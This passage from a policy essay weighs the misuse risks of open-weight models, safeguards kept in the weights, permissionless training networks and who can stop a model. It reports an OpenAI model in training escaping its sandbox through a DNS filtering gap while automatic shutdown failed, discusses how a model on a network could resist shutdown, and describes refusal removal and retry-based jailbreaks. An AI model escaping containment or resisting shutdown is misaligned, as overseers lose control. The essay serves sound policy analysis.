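A company that serves a model from its own computers can limit misuse in several ways. It can require proof of identity before it unlocks risky uses. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, to block what the model fails to refuse. Its staff can monitor accounts over weeks and ban users who seem to be planning a crime. When someone finds a way around these safeguards, the company can change them for every user at once.

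Most of these measures require control over access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor, screen or ban everyone who uses them. The published model is still trained to refuse some requests, but people who have the weights can often remove those refusals easily with further training.

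| Safeguard | Company serving a closed model | Published weights | Permissionless network serving a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes, and the company can improve them | Yes, until a user removes them | Yes, if users can't obtain or alter the weights |
| Classifiers | Yes | Only if the user chooses to run them | Only if every serving machine runs them honestly |
| Monitoring | Yes | No | Patchy: each machine sees some requests |
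| Account bans | Yes, though users may return through resellers | No | Weak: a banned user can open another account |
| Identity checks | Yes | No | Only if somebody acts as gatekeeper |

In a permissionless network, strangers own the machines that answer requests. A check like TOPLOC could show that a stranger ran the required model, but not that they turned away a banned customer.

Publishing a model's weights leaves some controls in place at first, because the best open models need large machines. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes. Most people would have to rent it from a hosting company, which can choose to monitor its customers. But customers can look for a host that doesn't, and the need for a host fades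 over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models on consumer chips take a year or less to match frontier performance.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They ask researchers to specify the threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of additional harm. Researchers should also consider how easily society could defend itself against that harm, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assessed earlier studies against these steps and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

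To show that an open model increases the risk of phishing, a study would have to show not only that the model can write a convincing phishing email, but also that the email fools more people, or costs less, than one a criminal could already produce.

The answer depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Suppose a new closed model can find a type of software flaw, and defenders who use it need eight months to fix the flaws. Once an open model can do the same, criminals cause $10 million of damage a month until the fixes are finished. Suppose also that if the first developer didn't publish such an open model, another would two months later.

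| Gap between closed and open model | Months of exposure | Total damage | Damage added by the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | $50 million | $20 million |
| 7 months | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 8 months or more | 0 | None | None |

If criminals could already cause $4 million of damage a month through stolen accounts on the closed model, the first release would add only $12 million in the top row, or $6 million a month for two months.

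The gap helps only if defenders can use it to prepare. If they needed three years, as they might for a biological threat, a seven-month gap would leave them exposed for 29 months and a three-month gap for 33. A few months help a great deal when companies can quickly patch the affected software, but very little when defense requires new vaccines or laboratories.

### How far behind open models are

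On general benchmarks, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model first reached 93 days before that date. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures change daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

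Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, for questions they can see. If so, rankings based on public tests understate the gap.

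In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months came from two kinds of test on the earlier GLM-5.2. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to break into.

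AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. Epoch AI's later and slightly longer estimate used different tests, so it doesn't show that the trend has reversed. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of six or seven months, open models would have reached that level in October or November. However, AISI warns that the lag before those jumps doesn't predict whether open models will make them too.

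### Who has misused which models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that its officials had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials as saying that attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers supply access to a company's model without the company's permission, so the company may never learn who is using it.

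The statement supports both sides to some extent, because the officials blame both open weights and poorly controlled access to closed models, and give no figures for either. A company can at least cut off a reseller once it notices one, but nobody can cut off a criminal who has downloaded a model.

It also helps with the question of marginal risk. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports the officials as saying that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" and that none of the weaknesses were new. Organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks through ordinary good practice. AI added speed, persistence and low cost.

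Open models have probably contributed most to the last of these. In AISI's network test, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker who gets about 70 attempts for the price of one may not mind, especially when many targets are badly defended.

Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. Some used older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. In the worst case, starting a new session and trying again was enough. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked the agent for a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries.

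Epoch AI tested a more demanding use in October. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. This was research, not a crime, but it suggests that open models can now do more than repeat old attacks.

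Determined people also abuse closed products. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind five campaigns, two of them from Russia. One of the Russian campaigns had used OpenAI's models to write comments in several European languages. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the American presidential election. None of these campaigns seems to have attracted much attention.

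OpenAI's controls didn't prevent these campaigns, but the company could search its records, close the accounts and tell the public. If the operators had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had only the published articles and comments to work from. This difference also distorts the count of known cases. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open ones to avoid its monitoring. Closed models could therefore appear in more published cases even if open ones do more harm.

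### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer can't monitor a downloaded model, but it can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model before releasing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

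The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models further on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, and their resistance was more than ten times that of models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is much better than a refusal that a user can remove cheaply, but the attack was still small. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, it took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern data-centre chip could do in roughly nine hours. A government or well-funded group could mount a much larger attack, but it would need the missing text, and people who already have good instructions for making a weapon need the model less.

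The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several. Filters also make mistakes, and a larger model might learn a lot from the few documents they miss.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to deal with those mistakes. The method steers what the model learns from dangerous documents into a chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. What the model learns from some unlabeled dangerous documents also ends up in those weights, so the labels needn't be perfect. In a test on a small model, an attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore the deleted biology as with an older method that made a finished model "unlearn" it. The test used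 ordinary biology from Wikipedia, and it isn't clear how well the method works on frontier models.

Neither approach does much to prevent hacking. A model could lack most details about dangerous biological viruses and still be useful to nearly everyone, but the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

The leading open models of 2026 don't appear to have any effective protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, and that it was only a few months behind the best closed models on such work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

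A permissionless network could filter its training data too, and outsiders could check the published dataset. But the network would have more trouble making contributors stick to that dataset. Gauntlet allows them to train on extra text if their updates improve the model, so a contributor could add back the documents that the filter removed. To catch this, the validator would have to test for dangerous knowledge as well as for better predictions.

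### Does wide access help defenders more?

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines to look for security flaws without sending details of its network to another company, and the supplier can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. A defender in a country without access to the best closed models may have no alternative to an open one.

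Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that attackers and defenders benefit equally. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker needs a method that works, but a hospital with the same model also has to decide who may let it change live systems, when those systems can go offline, and who is to blame if the repair breaks something.

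Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, however, the NCSC reported a marked rise. By November, according to Johnson, American policymakers were worried about outages that seemed to result partly from so much patching. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. The systems that remain might be much safer, but only the organisations that survive would benefit.

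Defenders need capable models, which is a good argument for broad access, but equipping them doesn't always require publishing the weights. Because open models lag behind closed ones, a lab can give defenders its best model months before criminals get an equivalent. This works only for defenders the lab chooses to give access to. Small organisations and people in countries the lab doesn't serve may have to wait for an open model, which attackers get at the same time.

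### The debate in Washington

By June 2026, some observers thought the debate over access was nearly settled. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had come so close to the frontier that restricting Anthropic's Mythos would achieve little. AISI's figures suggest this was premature, since a delay of several months can be enough to fix many flaws. Uren's argument is stronger as a warning that organisations should prepare as if attackers will soon have the same abilities.

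Kimi K3 made the issue urgent in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI (2026)*, drawing on Axios, reports that American officials considered cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchases and other regulatory pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined whether to put several Chinese labs on a list that would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

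On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter supporting open weights. They feared that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They also claimed that open weights could "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

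Most of the letter's signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Chipmakers and cloud companies can profit from open models whoever makes them. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had launched a closed model that spring. OpenAI signed later, so support for the letter didn't depend only on whether a company sold closed models.

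Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of frontier labs organised another, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, while the open-weights letter had the support of more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argues that the two letters are more compatible than they look, because AI could spread through the economy in open form while a few companies kept control of frontier development and helped write its rules.

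The government's answer was similar. In early August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that new guidelines would ask developers of the most capable closed American models to submit them voluntarily for government testing before release, but would exempt American open-weight models (Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The proposed ban concerned Chinese models, and there is no sign that officials came close to banning open weights in general.

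As a safety measure, the exemption is odd because it applies the earliest checks to the models that a company can still withdraw. It makes more sense if open models stay several months behind closed ones, since the government will usually have tested similar abilities in a closed model first. But that test would have covered a model whose developer controlled its safeguards, and an exempt model could be released without any.

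Businesses would probably have obeyed a ban on Chinese models, but criminals could still have downloaded the files, so the ban would have reduced American dependence on Chinese companies more than it reduced misuse. In mid-September, the Open Source Initiative joined calls for more American open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), citing competition, local control and cost. These reasons don't settle whether such models should come with stronger safeguards.

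### What a permissionless network adds

At present, the models that permissionless networks train add almost nothing to misuse. A criminal can download Covenant-72B, which was trained on such a network, but can also download Kimi K3, which has nearly forty times as many weights and is far more capable. Kimi K3 would still be available even if training over open networks were completely banned.

Open networks could add more to the risk of misuse by serving models than by training them. A person who can't afford a machine with 1,400 gigabytes of memory has to use a hosting company, which may keep records and can close the account. A network of anonymous machines that served the same model in exchange for crypto tokens would remove this obstacle. Its operators could choose not to keep logs, and a user refused by one machine could try another. The network wouldn't need a breakthrough in training,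 because it could use weights that a company had already published.

If a Protocol Model's weights stayed hidden, as Long claims they would, users couldn't train away its refusals. They could still look for prompts that get around them, and the network would need a way to spot repeat offenders without knowing who they were.

The marginal risk of network training would rise sharply if companies stopped publishing strong models, whether by choice or under government pressure. A network two years behind the labs might then offer the most capable model available to download. It would also be the hardest source to shut down, because a government would have no company to persuade.

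## Who can stop a model

A government that wants to shut down a permissionless network has no company it can order to do so. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the networks he wants to build. At a lab, a few people can stop a model by cutting the power to its servers or disconnecting a data centre. A model on a permissionless network keeps running as long as the contributors still online together hold all of it.

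### How a model could outlast attempts to stop it

Long is mainly worried about a model that can influence people, which it could do without being conscious or having aims of its own. Its alignment might have failed, or its trainers might have designed it to be persuasive. It could then recruit more machines while others were trying to shut it down. He writes that all participants would have to withdraw their computers within a short time to stop it.

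His own design doesn't quite require that. A Protocol Model is cut into slices, and several contributors hold a copy of each. The model fails once every copy of any one slice is gone. Suppose 1,000 contributors each hold one of 100 slices, so there are ten copies of each slice, and each contributor leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others. All ten copies of a given slice disappear with probability *q*¹⁰, so the model survives with probability (1 − *q*¹⁰)¹⁰⁰.

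| Chance that each contributor leaves | Chance that the model keeps running |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | Almost 0% |

In this example, stopping the model would require about 70% of contributors to leave. The ten holders of a single slice could also stop it by themselves, provided nobody else had saved a copy. In either case, they would have to leave at about the same time. If they left over several days, the network could copy each slice to someone new before its last holder was gone. Where every contributor holds the whole model, as in Covenant-72B, one remaining copy is enough to keep it available.

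Money makes a coordinated exit less likely. Contributors who leave give up their income, and newcomers would also have to refuse to replace them. The incentive to stay or join could even grow as people leave. If a network pays out $100,000 in tokens a day, 1,000 contributors earn $100 each. If 900 quit, the remaining 100 earn $1,000 each. The token's price might collapse in a public emergency, which would remove that incentive, but nobody could count on it.

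### Wrecking a training run on purpose

Long mentions one emergency remedy, in which outsiders join a dangerous training run and keep uploading harmful updates until training fails. This would work only if the network checked a sample of updates rather than every update, and relied on forfeited deposits to discourage cheating.

Suppose outsiders submit 1,000 bad updates in every 20-minute round, each backed by a $1,500 stake, and validators check 5% of them. The outsiders would lose about 50 stakes, or $75,000, per round, and $5.4 million a day. A government could afford that. If checks took so little compute that the network could run one on every update before using it, the same attack would cost $1.5 million per round and achieve nothing.

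A network needs better checking to keep saboteurs out, but the same checking also keeps out people with a good reason to sabotage the run, a drawback its developers rarely mention. Long thinks the only way left to stop the run might then be physical, such as disrupting the communications that connect the machines.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds, though. Bad updates can ruin a model that is still in training, but they don't affect a finished one, and the network could go back to a version saved before the attack. Anyone with enough money can also mount such an attack, including a rival company that wants the run to fail.

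### Published weights still need computers

Nobody can recall published weights, but Kryś and colleagues argue that this is a different problem from a network that nobody can shut down. Most people can't afford the machines that a large model needs, so a government can go to whoever runs the data centre, even if the model's developer has no control over it.

In a true peer-to-peer network, machines would share out the work among themselves, without a central server or an organisation giving instructions. If one machine failed, the others would reorganise and accept a replacement. Kryś and colleagues see no obvious point where anyone could intervene in such a network, and they think the problem would be worse for agents, which act on their own.

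The distinction matters most for the largest models, since small ones already run on personal computers. It also refers to a kind of network that nobody had fully built as of 2025. Covenant-72B's contributors needed data-centre chips and exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, so either the chips' owners or Cloudflare could have interrupted the run.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how someone can stop an AI system through its software, internet connections, chips or power supply. The people who control these may have no connection to the developer. An official who couldn't find a network's developer could still ask internet providers to block the network's machines. But the official would have to find those machines, perhaps hundreds in several countries,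 and persuade enough of their owners or providers to act before the network replaced the machines it lost.

### OpenAI's September pause

A lab has to persuade fewer people than an open network does to stop a model, but its off switch can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model was practising web searches during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

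Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI took nearly three hours to stop the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, so that it could confirm it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again. The pause lasted several days, ending on 1 October, and OpenAI didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

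In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a replacement for the failed mechanism. The new system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds do not include the time between the model first doing something wrong and that decision. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. If the September breach happened again and monitoring took just as long to notice it, the model would be online for about 16 minutes instead of 165.

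Control Room also stops the models if Control Room itself goes down. Engineers who build open networks instead want training to continue when any machine fails. This resilience makes a network of unreliable home computers usable, but also hard to stop. A network's designers could choose OpenAI's approach, but every contributor would then depend on one central system.

OpenAI's arrangement has a different weakness, because the company that decides when to stop, and when it has tested enough to start again, loses money while it waits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November account of its safeguards, says frontier training now runs without live internet access. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise only if they learn about failures, and most of the evidence is in OpenAI's own records.

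### How Bittensor froze its ledger

The best-known emergency on an open AI network began on 2 July 2024, when thieves started emptying the accounts of Bittensor users who had installed a tampered copy of the network's software. They took tokens worth about $8 million.

The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, also ran the computers that maintained its ledger. By its own account, the foundation noticed unusual transfers about 20 minutes after the thefts began. Some 15 minutes later, it put those computers behind a firewall and switched the whole chain into a "safe mode", in which the ledger kept running but accepted no transactions. Token-holders had no time to vote. The freeze applied to every user, including those who had never installed the tampered software.

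This was a sensible response, and the thieves would probably have taken more if the foundation had waited for a vote. But it was possible only because one organisation controlled the ledger. Bittensor was permissionless in the sense that anyone could join, yet a few people could suspend everyone's transactions in about a quarter of an hour. (Central control was still a sore point in 2026, when Covenant AI left the network.)

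The freeze is weaker evidence about whether a model can be stopped. The foundation could stop contributors from moving the tokens they earned, but it couldn't turn off their computers, which were in homes, offices and rented data centres. If people run a model for money, freezing their tokens might stop it over several weeks, as they realise they are paying for electricity and can't spend what they earn. A freeze wouldn't help much against a model that was already doing serious damage and had to be stopped within hours.

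A network can have a kind of off switch, at least while a central party runs its ledger. If Bittensor had been as decentralised as its supporters wanted, nobody could have frozen it so quickly during the theft, and the thieves would have had longer to steal. A dangerous model on such a network would also be harder to stop quickly.

### The order to Anthropic

The opposite danger is that a model can be stopped too easily. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

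The letter forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. This covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone, including Americans.

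The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could find too.

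Anthropic later published test results that support its side. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on those still available.

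### The legal basis for the order

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

Officials had often sent such "is informed" letters, which take effect immediately, to companies that sold chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners everywhere and to products that no export rule had previously restricted. The letters are normally private, and the public saw this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

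It is also doubtful that export controls cover remote use of a model. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the provider's computers. Harvard Law Review asks whether the provider has exported anything. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to such use. He finds the government's legal theory plausible but says Congress should set proper standards.

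Few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

The two sides settled the matter within three weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for research.

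The settlement left the government with considerable influence. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick kept the option to restore the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the government had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Users outside the United States lost a product for 18 days because of a decision they had no part in, and got it back on terms that two American parties had negotiated. This is close to what Long fears for smaller countries.

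Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to rule out that officials acted out of spite, though these facts don't prove it.

Published weights would have survived the order, as would a Protocol Model on a fully decentralised network, but both would also survive a justified order. Anthropic itself accepts in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is transparent, fair and set out in law.

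### Who should hold the switch?

By the autumn, many politicians wanted a more formal power to stop models. In an October essay, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), the legal scholar Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen address these proposals and warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The June order is a useful test of all three questions because it was in effect a kill switch, though nobody had designed it as one.

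The leading American proposal on who should decide to stop a model is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in July in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would at least give this power a basis in statute, which it lacked in June. But it depends on each model having a developer who can carry out the order.

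ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that companies' own switches aren't enough. A developer who notices a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right person. Governments might have to stop several companies at once, but they have no system for doing so. ControlAI also suggests an international switch. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. A national switch would have little effect in a country that hosts few of the computers running AI models.

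How much to shut off depends on the emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block one internet address or many. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company may only need to close an account. If an agent has escaped and nobody knows where it is running, officials may need several broader measures at once. Some commercial products already offer a choice of how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce-owned company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to act.

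Judged this way, the June order was far too broad. The reported problem was one technique for bypassing one model's safeguards, and Anthropic eventually dealt with it by adding a classifier. The order cut off all users of two models, including the partners who were using Mythos to defend computer systems. If Sacks's account is right, the government could reply that Anthropic had refused a narrower fix.

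The grounds for a shutdown are the hardest part to define. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials should know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who controls that measure and how to confirm that it worked. These questions are useful for deciding how to stop an incident, but not for deciding whether it is serious enough to justify a shutdown. Officials may act too late if they wait for proof, but acting on suspicion could have led them to shut down Fable for something that any cheap model could do.

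A switch can also cause harm by existing. A 2024 proposal, summarised by Slashdot, described chips that would stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their digital licence, and warned that criminals might try to take over such a system. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further, claiming that the switch itself would bring about the disaster. That is hard to believe of a switch that stops one company's research models, but easier to believe of one that could shut down every AI system on which hospitals, banks and power companies depend.

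Unlike the other proposals, a rule requiring licensed chips could stop a network that has no developer. Covenant-72B's contributors used the kind of data-centre chips that the rule would cover. It wouldn't affect chips already sold without the licensing feature, or home computers if they were exempt.

### Requiring several parties to agree

The power would be less dangerous if no person or government could use it alone. Another proposal, published alongside the chip proposal, would require several parties to approve risky training before it could go ahead on a large scale. Buterin's hardware pause would similarly require three international bodies to sign every week for the machines to keep running.

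Both schemes require agreement to carry on, so any one party can stop the work. Requiring agreement to stop has very different effects. Suppose five independent bodies share a switch, and each recognises the danger in 90% of real emergencies and wrongly votes to stop in 5% of false alarms. The third column below assumes only a 70% chance of reaching each body in time.

| Votes needed to stop | Stops a real emergency, all bodies reachable | Stops a real emergency, each reachable 70% of the time | Stops for a false alarm, all bodies reachable |
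|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Almost 100% | 99% | 23% |
| Three of five | 99% | 73% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | 10% | Almost 0% |

A majority rule appears to work very well as long as every voter responds. If some don't, more than a quarter of real emergencies continue. Buterin's scheme avoids this problem but causes more false alarms, because a missing signature also stops the machines, much as OpenAI's models stop when Control Room fails.

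The two rules could be combined so that any one of the five bodies could order a 48-hour stop, but three would have to agree to extend it. A false alarm would then keep a model offline for two days. Under this rule, the Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable on the evening of 12 June, but by the 14th it would have had to convince two other bodies that the Amazon report justified a longer ban. The rule would also have to limit repeated orders, or one body could keep a model offline by issuing a new order every two days.

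The calculation assumes that the bodies judge independently. Five American agencies under one president would not, and even bodies in five countries might all rely on the same laboratory's report. Bodies in different countries would be harder to pressure all at once but slower to convene.

An open network could adopt a rule like this and stay open to contributors. Five known institutions might hold keys to its ledger, and any three of them could freeze payments, as the Opentensor Foundation did alone. Outsiders would know whom to ask for a stop, and no single organisation could abuse the power. Contributors who objected could still copy the ledger and carry on without the five institutions. In a Protocol Model, they would need at least one holder of every slice to join them. That would be difficult if only a few people objected, but fairly easy if most contributors were making money.

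## Who owns and governs a network

Contributors who earn money from a network have a reason to keep it going, but they don't necessarily own it. A token can carry a right to income, a right to use the model, or a vote, and a network can grant one of these without the others. Covenant-72B's contributors, for example, received tokens they could sell, but no special access to the model and no vote on how to train it.

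Each subnet on Bittensor has a registered owner, but ordinary token-holders have no part in that ownership. The network registers a subnet to a single account on the ledger, with no built-in way to divide it (Alea Research, 2025). A proposal from September 2025 would split a subnet into shares that give holders both income and a say in decisions.

### Access that contributors can sell

In Long's Protocol Models, contributors earn credentials by training the model. Anyone who wants to use the finished model needs one of these credentials, so contributors can sell theirs to users, much as a lab sells access to its models.

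Long argues that these credentials have value only if nobody can copy the whole model, because a data centre can run a model more cheaply than the contributors' scattered computers. Suppose the network spends $1.20 on answering a batch of requests, and a data centre with the same weights would spend $1.00. If the network charges $2.00, it has 80 cents to share among the credential-holders. But a company that had copied the weights could charge $1.10 and take all the customers, having paid nothing towards the training. Contributors who foresaw this wouldn't join.

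Hiding the weights doesn't guarantee an income, though. If a free open-weight model does the job about as well, data centres can offer that one for $1.10. The best open models are only months behind the labs' own, so a Protocol Model would have to beat them and stay ahead long enough to earn back its training cost.

The credentials could also end up with a few people. Contributors need to be able to sell them, so a rich buyer could collect them after training. That buyer would also gain control if votes transferred with the credentials, so a network would need to decide whether they do before it started.

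### Hiding a model from the people who train it

A dishonest contributor to a Protocol Model could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every slice. Long and colleagues try to prevent this by continually changing the slices so that those collected at different times don't fit together.

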